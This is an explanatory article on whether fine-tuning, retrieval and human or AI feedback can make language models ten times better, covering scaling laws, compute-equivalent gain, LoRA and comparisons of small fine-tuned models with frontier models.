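# Can fine-tuning, retrieval and human or AI feedback make language models ten times better?

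## The 2023 claim and the three routes it named

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Until 2023 their makers improved them mainly by building bigger models and training them on more text. On 9 October 2023 the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil released an episode of their podcast No Priors, *Model Quality, Fine Tuning & Meta Sponsoring Open Source Ecosystem*, about where the next large gain might come from. Its published description opens with the question "What Does it Take to Improve by 10x or 100x?" According to the description, Guo and Gil discussed fine-tuning models for different uses, retrieval systems that fetch documents for a model (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), and feedback systems in which people (RLHF) or other models (RLAIF) judge a model's answers. They also discussed hallucinations,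 the false statements that language models produce in a confident tone. The description does not define "10x" or give a figure for any of the three routes.

### Pretraining and its diminishing returns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What it writes depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. The large models of 2023 had tens or hundreds of billions of them. Pretraining sets their values. A training program feeds the model text from a huge corpus, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this for hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. The loss measures the average prediction error, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct tokens. Researchers call the resulting model a base model and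 all later training post-training.

The cost of pretraining depends on the training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the usual approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

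More compute lowers the loss in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, so long as only one of them is the bottleneck. A simple form of the law for compute is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is a floor that the loss approaches and never passes, $a$ is a constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how much each increase in compute brings. In many experiments on language models $\alpha$ is small, and as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a large multiple of the compute then brings only a modest fall in loss. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 0.05. Ten times the compute removes about 11 percent of the loss above the floor. Another tenfold increase removes 11 percent of what remains. To halve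 the loss above the floor, a developer would need $2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the same pattern more loosely in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that view, each equal step forward takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. This is why a technique that gives the same step with few resources is so attractive, and why researchers sometimes measure such a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match it.

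The power law is an empirical fit, and its slope varies across experimental settings. It also does not determine how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending it mostly on bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and tokens should instead grow at the same rate. They then built Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model of 280 billion parameters, but with 70 billion parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

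The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Gopher and GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the ChatGPT models, had only one or two, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). With $D = 20N$, the formula for compute becomes $C \approx 120N^2$, so ten times the compute calls for a model only about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. By 2023 there was good evidence that the number of parameters was a poor guide to a model's quality, or to how much its developer had spent on training it.

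### Why the question came up in 2023

In April 2023 Altman told an audience at MIT that the era of giant models was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways". Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, pointed to cost as a likely motive, since training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had reportedly cost $100 million. VentureBeat's *OpenAI chief says age of giant AI models is ending* went further and presented the remark as an admission that cost and diminishing returns were ending the growth of models.

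The Decoder's *Large language models* reported that Altman compared the race for more parameters to the chip industry's race for clock speed in the 1990s and 2000s, a number that phone buyers now hardly look at even though the chips are far more powerful. Altman said that parameter counts might well keep rising, but that the goal should be capability, and that several smaller models working together might be one way to reach it.

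Raza Habib, who ran the software company Humanloop, heard a fuller version of the claim at a meeting between Altman and about twenty developers, and published notes of it as *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (2023). According to Habib, the articles about the end of giant models had misrepresented Altman, and OpenAI's internal data still showed larger models performing better, as the scaling laws predicted. But the company could not repeat the pace of the preceding years, in which it had made its models millions of times bigger. Habib expected them to double or triple in size each year instead. His notes are second-hand, but they are more consistent with the arithmetic above than the headlines are.

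*What Builders Talk About When They Talk About AI* (Wang, 2023) collected the views of others in the industry that September, and some were openly betting on scale. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, expected the cost of the most expensive models to rise from about $100 million in 2023 to about $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps as much as $10 billion in 2025, with a huge increase in capabilities if the scaling laws held. Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, saw no evidence that the gains from more data and compute were running out. Ali Ghodsi of the data company Databricks focused instead on customers, many of whom wanted small, cheap models that did one job very accurately. Ghodsi thought nobody had quite found the "holy grail", a way to get good results by making small modifications to one large model.

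The alternatives had a more practical appeal for a company without $100 million to spend. In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4. A small job, with 100,000 tokens of examples and three passes over them, cost $2.40. OpenAI said in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* that a fine-tuned version could match or outperform GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks. That is a striking return on a few dollars, but the claim is limited to narrow tasks and comes from the company selling the service.

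Scaling continued anyway. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 125-fold every three years. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, some 850 times as many as Chinchilla. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than Amodei forecast.

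However, developers did change the kind of training they scaled up. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning* reported that Altman later began calling pretraining the "old world" and wanted to combine much bigger pretrained models with reasoning. By then OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, on tasks with clear right and wrong answers, such as mathematics and programming. In a later talk at Stanford, Altman still said that betting against the scaling of language models seemed "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*.

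### What each route changes

A company with several thousand contracts might want a model to answer its employees' questions about them. An employee might ask, for example, how much notice the company must give to end the lease on one of its warehouses.

A base model might not answer a question about a lease at all. It has been trained to continue text, and a list of further questions about leases is a plausible continuation. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, early models were unhelpful because nobody had trained them to follow instructions. OpenAI addressed this by training them further on instruction data. All commercial chatbots have had some training of this kind, so the company in the example starts with a model that at least tries to answer.

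**Fine-tuning** continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task, a field or a style, and so it changes the weights. Suppose the chatbot responds to the question about the warehouse with four paragraphs of general advice on commercial leases. The legal department wants the notice period, the clause number and the last day for sending the letter, always in that order. It writes a few hundred questions with answers in that form, and training on them shifts the weights until the model uses the form without being told to. OpenAI's early customers used fine-tuning for much the same purposes: to make a model follow instructions more closely, keep to a format or write in the tone of a brand. Some of them cut the length of their prompts by up to 90 percent, because the instructions were now in the weights. (The service itself is on its way out. OpenAI closed it to new users in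 2026 and is winding it down.)

A well-formatted answer can still be wrong. The notice period for this warehouse appears in one document, which was almost certainly not in the pretraining corpus, and training on a handful of examples may not store it in the weights either. Kelvin Guu, a Google research scientist who had worked on some of the first retrieval-based language models, told Guo and Gil in an earlier episode, *Personalizing AI Models with Kelvin Guu* (2023), that a fact has to appear often enough in the training text before a model can recall it accurately. Otherwise the model may well give a plausible number, such as ninety days, in the format the lawyers asked for.

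**Retrieval** deals with this by changing the input and leaving the weights alone. The simplest version needs no search, as when Amodei suggested in Wang's collection uploading a legal contract and asking the model for its five most unusual terms. With several thousand contracts, a search system has to choose which pages the model gets. In the method Guu described, the system turns each document and the user's question into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. It then gives the model the documents nearest to the question, so the model can base its answer on the clause itself. If the landlord and the company sign an amendment, someone adds the file to the datastore, the collection the system searches, and the next answer can use it without retraining.

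Guu also said that retrieval works very well for a precise fact, such as a wifi password, but is the wrong tool for teaching a model a programming language that only one company uses. Fetching one piece of code will not teach the model the language, whereas training on all of the company's code can. A contract's notice period is like the password, but a drafting style that a legal department has built up over thirty years, full of terms with private meanings, is closer to the programming language.

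**Feedback** changes the weights, as fine-tuning does, but trains the model on judgements of its own answers. Suppose the search has found both the lease and a later amendment, and it is unclear whether the amendment covers this warehouse. One answer says only ninety days. Another adds that the amendment may have shortened the period and tells the employee to check. A lawyer would find it tedious to write an ideal answer for every such doubt, but can quickly tell which of the two is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters make many such comparisons. Developers typically use them to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure but uses a model as the rater, which makes the judgements much cheaper but raises the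 question of how good they are.

Guu said that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were still relevant because developers cannot just tell a model in the prompt to stop making things up and expect that to work.

Real projects combine the routes. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, wanted a model that knew American case law, and it tried careful prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning before turning to OpenAI for a larger project. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes how the two companies trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of additional material, changed its post-training and added feedback from attorneys. The attorneys preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 97 percent of the time, and its factual responses increased by 83 percent. Training on 10 billion tokens is closer to a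 small pretraining run than to fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. Because the project changed the training text, the later training and the feedback all at once, those two figures can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

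## What "ten times better" can mean

The two figures for Harvey's legal model support very different claims about how much better it is. A 97 percent preference rate is odds of about 32 to 1, which could justify calling the model thirty times better. But factual responses rose by 83 percent, and by that measure the model is less than twice as good.

The No Priors description gives no unit for "ten times better", but it could refer to any of five measures: the error rate, the odds that people prefer the answers, the parameters or compute needed for equal quality, the cost of equal quality, or the length of task a model can complete. Their results differ, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

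### Errors, odds and prices

Suppose a model that reads notice periods out of leases improves from 90 percent accuracy to 99 percent. It now gets one lease in a hundred wrong instead of ten, so its errors have fallen tenfold, but its accuracy has risen by only a tenth. Someone who asks one question a week may hardly notice. The difference is large when a job has many steps and every step has to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting 20 of them right in a row rises from $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 percent, to $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 percent.

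Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same arithmetic to ask how long a task can get before the chance of finishing it without a mistake falls to some level $s$. With accuracy $p$ at each step, the length is

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 90 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of six or seven steps, and one with 99 percent accuracy has an even chance of completing one of about 69. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, provided that its accuracy is the same at every step and it never repairs a mistake.

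Real models break the first condition. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then gave them one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. A score on single questions can therefore be a poor guide to performance on long tasks.

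When raters compare two systems, the result is a win rate $w$, and the odds are $w/(1-w)$. The Elo scale, which comes from chess, turns odds into a difference in rating:

$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$$

An 85 percent win rate is odds of 5.7 to 1, or about 300 Elo points. Odds of 10 to 1 require a win rate of 91 percent, or 400 points. Harvey's 97 percent win rate is about 600 points. None of these numbers measures how much better the preferred answers are. If one model's answers were always slightly better and every attorney noticed, the win rate would be 100 percent and the odds infinite.

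A company that pays for millions of answers may care more about price. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo that matches GPT-4 on one narrow task makes that task cheaper, though GPT-4 could already do it. Prices also fall without any effort from the customer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate from Gundlach and colleagues' *Price of Progress* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, not counting cheaper hardware. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes a little over two years, so a claim about price should say when the prices were compared.

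Comparisons of size are ambiguous in another way. If a model matches one with ten times the parameters, the gain is equivalent to ten times the training compute when both were trained on the same amount of text, as all sizes of GPT-3 were. If the developer followed the Chinchilla rule and trained the larger model on ten times as much text, the gain is equivalent to a hundred times the compute.

### Length of task

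METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed experts on software and research tasks and ran AI systems on the same tasks. They defined a system's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a rate that gives a tenfold increase in roughly two years.

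Half the time is not good enough for most jobs. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate $p$ as

$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. If $\beta$ is 0.6, it is a tenth, and a user who asks for 80 percent reliability instead of 50 has given back a tenfold gain.

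How much improvement a tenfold rise in time horizon represents also depends on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for the systems and compared that with how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

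The kind of work matters even more. METR noted in January 2026 that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The error bars on its horizon estimates had usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and they were wider for the newest models. Only 31 of its tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had human times for just 5 of those and estimated the rest. With that much uncertainty, these measurements can detect a tenfold rise but not a 20 percent one.

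### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers who want one unit for all of this often use compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take models of one family, without the technique, and fit a curve $f$ to their scores against their training compute.
2. Apply the technique to a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its new score, $P^*$.
3. Read off the curve the compute $C'$ at which a model without the technique would reach $P^*$.
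4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

$$\text{gain} = \frac{C'}{C} = \frac{f^{-1}(P^*)}{C}$$

A real curve makes this easier to follow. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, trained models at five compute budgets, tested them on MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, and fitted

$$f(C) = 0.25 + \frac{0.6907}{1+\exp\left(-0.7968\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{2.48\times10^{22}}\right)}$$

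The curve starts at 25 percent, the score from guessing, and levels off at 94.07 percent, the assumed highest achievable score. If a technique lifts a model on this curve from 60 percent to 70, the compute-equivalent gain is about 5.6, although errors fall by only a quarter. Lifting a model from 80 percent to 90 also adds ten points, but the compute-equivalent gain is about 58 and errors fall by half.

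Ten times the compute takes the model from 60 percent to about 73 percent. Making a tenth as many errors would take it to 96 percent, which is above the ceiling, so no amount of pretraining would get it there on this test.

### The 2023 survey

Two months after the podcast, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) applied the measure to techniques that developers add after pretraining. It sorted them into five categories. Tool enhancements, which include retrieval, teach a model to use something like a calculator or a browser. Prompting changes the text that goes into the model. Scaffolding is software that organises the work of one or more copies of a model. Solution choice means generating many answers and picking one. Data enhancements produce more or better examples for fine-tuning, and the survey also put human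 feedback in this category.

These are examples from each category, with the comparison behind each figure:

| Category | Technique | Comparison | Gain | One-time compute, as share of pretraining | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | With 6.7 billion parameters, it beat the 175-billion GPT-3 on facts, mathematics and dates | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
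| Prompting | Chain of thought: examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | On mathematics, it helped Google's 62-billion PaLM more than growing to 540 billion parameters | about 9 | none | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which searches through many attempts at a task | GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with simple prompting on programming | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | A 6-billion model beat a 175-billion one on mathematical word problems | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
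| Data | Orca, a small model fine-tuned on explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | With 13 billion parameters, it roughly matched ChatGPT | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI, which took part in the work, summarised the gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute at less than 1 percent of the cost, though later in the same summary it put the typical range at 5 to 30. The cost covers only computing. One technique used about 0.001 percent of the pretraining compute but needed people to label 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds a label.

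Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published papers, without running experiments of their own. They looked for cases where a small model using a technique beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so they listed its gain as "over 20". Where they found no such pair, they used a near match or a fitted curve. For example, the 800,000 labels raised a score by 8 percentage points, and about 200 times the compute had raised it by 20. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the gain is $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

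When a benchmark had results for several pairs of models, Davidson and colleagues normally kept the highest figure, which pushes the estimates up. In the papers they drew on, researchers had also chosen their own benchmarks, and probably not the ones on which their techniques did worst. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the collection as a whole was informative. It does seem informative about the rough size of the gains, but not reliable enough to tell a factor of 5 from a factor of 10.

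### Where the measure breaks down

Davidson and colleagues' own reanalysis of chain-of-thought prompting is a reason for caution. The PaLM results gave a gain of about 9 on several tests and more than 67 on one letter puzzle. But the largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, so the increase in size improved its performance less than it should have, which made the technique look better by comparison. With data from a different family of models, they got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the formula gave a meaningless 0.05.

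The measure also fails where more compute hardly raises the score. Minerva was a version of PaLM trained further on scientific text. On a hard mathematics benchmark, the gain from that training, estimated from a line fitted to the PaLM models' scores, was 1,700, or 1.2 million with majority voting over the model's answers. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high. The PaLM models did poorly at every size, so the line was nearly flat and any real improvement translated into an enormous gain. A benchmark's ceiling has the same effect. On the MMLU curve, two extra points took about 1.4 times the compute at 60 percent and 7.7 times at 90 percent.

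Even a sound figure holds only for the test that produced it. Toolformer gained nothing in translation, although one of its tools was a translator. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many standard language tests. Gains also vary within a single benchmark. At the largest budget, Fang and colleagues' multiplier for retrieval ranged from 1.55 on humanities questions to 6.48 on a mixed group of other subjects. Pretraining a model with 20 times the compute would tend to improve it at nearly everything, whereas a gain of 20 from a calculator is an improvement only at arithmetic.

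Later work has made the method more careful, but these problems remain. In 2025 Epoch AI fitted a curve to OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate the compute-equivalent gain from training a model to reason at length. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about 9 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Results for other models and tests ranged from 1 to 100, with 10 as a central estimate. In Anthropic's models, only about half of the gain came from the training, and the rest from letting the model think for longer on each question. Thinking for longer uses more compute for every answer, but compute-equivalent gain counts only the compute used in training.

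The gain can also change with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target for the loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The gain also depends on the baseline. They estimate that the efficiency advantage of a series of ever larger modern models grows 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at a factor of two against an ordinary Transformer. Gains from separate improvements also do not simply multiply. Several improvements that should together have reduced compute by a factor of 21.7 reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

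Comparisons between different developers' models introduce another bias, because the amount of data a developer uses may be correlated with the quality of its methods. If the models with less data tend to have better methods, extra data looks less useful than it is, and progress in methods looks faster. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) estimates that this could overstate yearly progress about ninefold. Controlled experiments avoid this bias but can also mislead. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a new way of encoding word positions, draws straight lines between models whose compute differs by a factor of ten or more, and notes that this overestimates the gain. The true loss curve lies below the straight line, so the baseline looks worse than it is.

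A result is therefore most informative in its original units, reported with the test and the baseline. If accuracy figures are available, the reduction in errors is easy to add and needs no fitted curve. Compute-equivalent gain is worth adding when there are comparable models at several scales and the scores are well below the ceiling, but it applies only to that test at that scale.

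## Fine-tuning for a specific use: how it works, what it gains and where the gains end

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to fine-tuning in December 2021, one of its employees told AIwire (2021) that the difference between 85 and 95 percent accuracy could decide whether anyone would pay for a product. Going from 85 to 95 percent cuts errors by a factor of three. Later experiments have found both smaller and larger gains, nearly always on the task that the training examples covered.

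### Training on examples

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants. For the company with the leases, the prompt would contain an employee's question and the relevant clause, and the answer would be in the form the legal department wants.

The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. The training program joins the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ into one sequence, but it counts prediction errors only on the answer:

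$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token after reading the prompt and the answer so far. A token with a probability of 5 percent adds 3.0 to the sum, and one with 90 percent adds only 0.1. Because the sum covers only the answer's tokens, the model is trained to write the lawyers' answers but not the employees' questions. In a longer conversation, the developer can also leave some of the model's own replies out of the sum. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes a setting that keeps a reply as context but does not train the model to imitate it.

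After each batch of examples, the program moves every weight $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If it is too low, the model hardly changes in the time available, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. Developers usually find a good value by trying several.

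Developers compare the results on examples held out of the training set. Without such a test, they can't tell whether a model has learned the task or memorised the examples. After several passes through the same few hundred questions, a model may start to reproduce the answers it has seen while getting worse at new questions, which researchers call overfitting. OpenAI's service saves a copy of the model after each pass so that customers can go back to an earlier one.

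Fine-tuning can work with few examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. If those make no difference, it advises rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more. A developer can also have a larger model write the answers, then train a smaller model on the best of them, a method called distillation.

The quality of the answers in the training examples limits how good the fine-tuned model can be. OpenAI warns that if the people who wrote the answers agreed with each other on only 70 percent of cases, the model will probably not do better than that. Even a correct answer can do damage. If a lawyer writes from memory that a warehouse has a six-month notice period, but the prompt doesn't contain that clause, the example trains the model to give numbers it has no source for.

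### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. It needs a lot of memory because the program also has to store, for each weight, the direction of its next adjustment and some running averages, often at higher precision than the weight itself. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025).

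Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. (In practice a constant scales the product $BA$.) The width of $B$, which equals the height of $A$, is the rank $r$. A 4096 by 4096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ is 4096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4096, so the developer trains $2 \times 4096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ numbers, or one for every 128 in the original matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins training with exactly its original behaviour.

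Such a correction can't change $W$ in every way, because the product of these two matrices is only a sum of 16 simple patterns. LoRA works when the change a task needs is much simpler than the model itself.

LoRA saves less computation than memory. For an $N$ by $N$ matrix, full fine-tuning takes about $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the error back to the previous layer, and $N^2$ to work out how to change the weights. LoRA drops the last $N^2$ and adds $6Nr$ for its own two matrices. With $N = 4096$ and $r = 16$, it takes 67 percent as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

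The finished correction, called an adapter, is small enough that one server can hold a single copy of the base model and many adapters. A company could have one adapter for leases and another for employment contracts. Microsoft uses LoRA for fine-tuning in its Foundry platform.

Researchers had disagreed about how much quality LoRA gives up. Thinking Machines, an AI company that promotes fine-tuning, trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same final loss, under these conditions:

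- The developer applies LoRA to all layers, above all to the feed-forward layers that contain most of the parameters. Applying it only to the attention layers, as the original LoRA paper recommended, gave worse results even with the same number of trained parameters.
- The learning rate is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.
- The batches are not too large. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.
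- The adapter has room for what the dataset contains.

A rough calculation illustrates the last condition. Thinking Machines quotes an estimate that a neural network can store about 2 bits per parameter. Memorising a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. At rank 1, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million parameters, so at rank 16 it has about 48 million and can store roughly 100 million bits. A few hundred questions about leases come to perhaps 200,000 tokens, which fit easily. Memorising the 10 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained Harvey's legal model could take up to a hundred times the adapter's capacity.

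A LoRA adapter learns more slowly once it reaches its capacity. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested LoRA on programming and mathematics, with up to 20 billion tokens of training data, and found that it learned less than full fine-tuning. This limit hardly matters in reinforcement learning, because a score for a whole answer gives the adapter very little information to store. Thinking Machines got the same results with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning.

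### More examples or a bigger model

OpenAI tells customers to expect about the same improvement each time they double the number of examples. A customer can estimate that improvement by training once on half the examples and once on all of them, then comparing the results.

The most systematic early measurements come from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*. They pretrained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on translation and summarisation, using up to 25 million examples. The results fitted the formula

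$$L = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha}\,D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the prediction error on test examples, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $X$ is the size of the model and $E$ is a floor. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how fast the error above the floor shrinks. The fitted values imply these reductions:

| Task | Full fine-tuning, 10 times the examples | Full fine-tuning, model 10 times as large | LoRA, 10 times the examples | LoRA, model 10 times as large |
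|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 29% | 70% | 17% | 56% |
| English–Chinese translation | 28% | 54% | 6% | 51% |
| Summarisation | 18% | 42% | 7% | 22% |

In every case, increasing the model's size helped more than increasing the number of examples by the same factor. In German translation with full fine-tuning, a model ten times as large helped about as much as 2,900 times as many examples. If the fitted curve held that far, cutting the error above the floor to a tenth would take 4.6 million times as many examples, or a model about 84 times as large. With such a curve, a developer could not get a tenfold gain from more examples alone, unless they started with very few.

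Raising LoRA's rank barely improved results. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the best method depends on the task, with LoRA or an even lighter method suiting a few thousand examples and full fine-tuning suiting millions. They acknowledged that they might not have tuned LoRA well in every setting. Their formula also poorly predicted the results of the 16-billion-parameter English–Chinese model.

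Later work shows how much the value of a bigger model depends on the task. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to classify relationships between names in news and encyclopedia text. The 3-billion-parameter model scored no better than the 0.5-billion-parameter one. Translation requires a lot of knowledge about two languages, which a bigger model has more of, while choosing from a fixed list of labels seems to require much less.

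### Small specialised models against frontier models

Christou and Tsoumakas tested whether a small model can replace the largest ones on a single task. The model is given a sentence with two marked names and has to choose the relationship between them from a list. If the sentence says Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, the right label might be "place of birth".

They used LoRA to fine-tune base models, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on up to 200,000 labelled sentences. Training one of the smallest models took about 16 hours on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They then compared these models with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on seven sets of test questions. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of actual relationships it finds. The last column is the better frontier model's distance from a perfect score divided by the small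 model's distance.

| Test set | Types of relationship | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reduction in distance from a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 41 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 1.3 times |
| SemEval | 9 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.0 times |
| CoNLL04 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.919 | about 11 times |
| NYT11 | 24 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.5 times |
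| GIDS | 4 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.7 times |
| Re-DocRED | 96 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 1.6 times |
| REBEL | 268 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 3.2 times |
| Average score | | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 1.8 times |

The small model did better on all seven. By this measure, it was about ten times better only on CoNLL04, and it was less than twice as good on most of the others.

The comparison also favoured the small model. GPT-5.4 and Claude got a short prompt with the list of labels, no worked examples, and their default settings, which for GPT-5.4 meant no reasoning before the answer. Only an exact label counted as correct. The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of sentences labelled in the same style, and its prompt contained two worked examples. A version that Christou and Tsoumakas trained and tested without such examples averaged 0.71, barely ahead of GPT-5.4. A fine-tuned Llama model with 3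 billion parameters still reached 0.82 without them, so most of the advantage comes from fine-tuning. More careful prompting might narrow the gap, but they did not test that.

They tested whether the labels were the important part. Before fine-tuning one model on relationships in fiction, they trained it further on unlabelled literary text, which brought no meaningful improvement. RoBERTa, a much older kind of language model built for classification, also beat both frontier models once it was trained on the labels. The small models largely learned how the people who made these datasets draw their distinctions. Fine-tuning teaches that well, but someone has to label the sentences first.

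The same recipe sometimes failed completely. One 3-billion-parameter model scored zero because it wrote the start of a chain of reasoning instead of a label. Another scored 0.28 because it mixed up the label lists of different datasets. Without a held-out test, a developer might have deployed either model.

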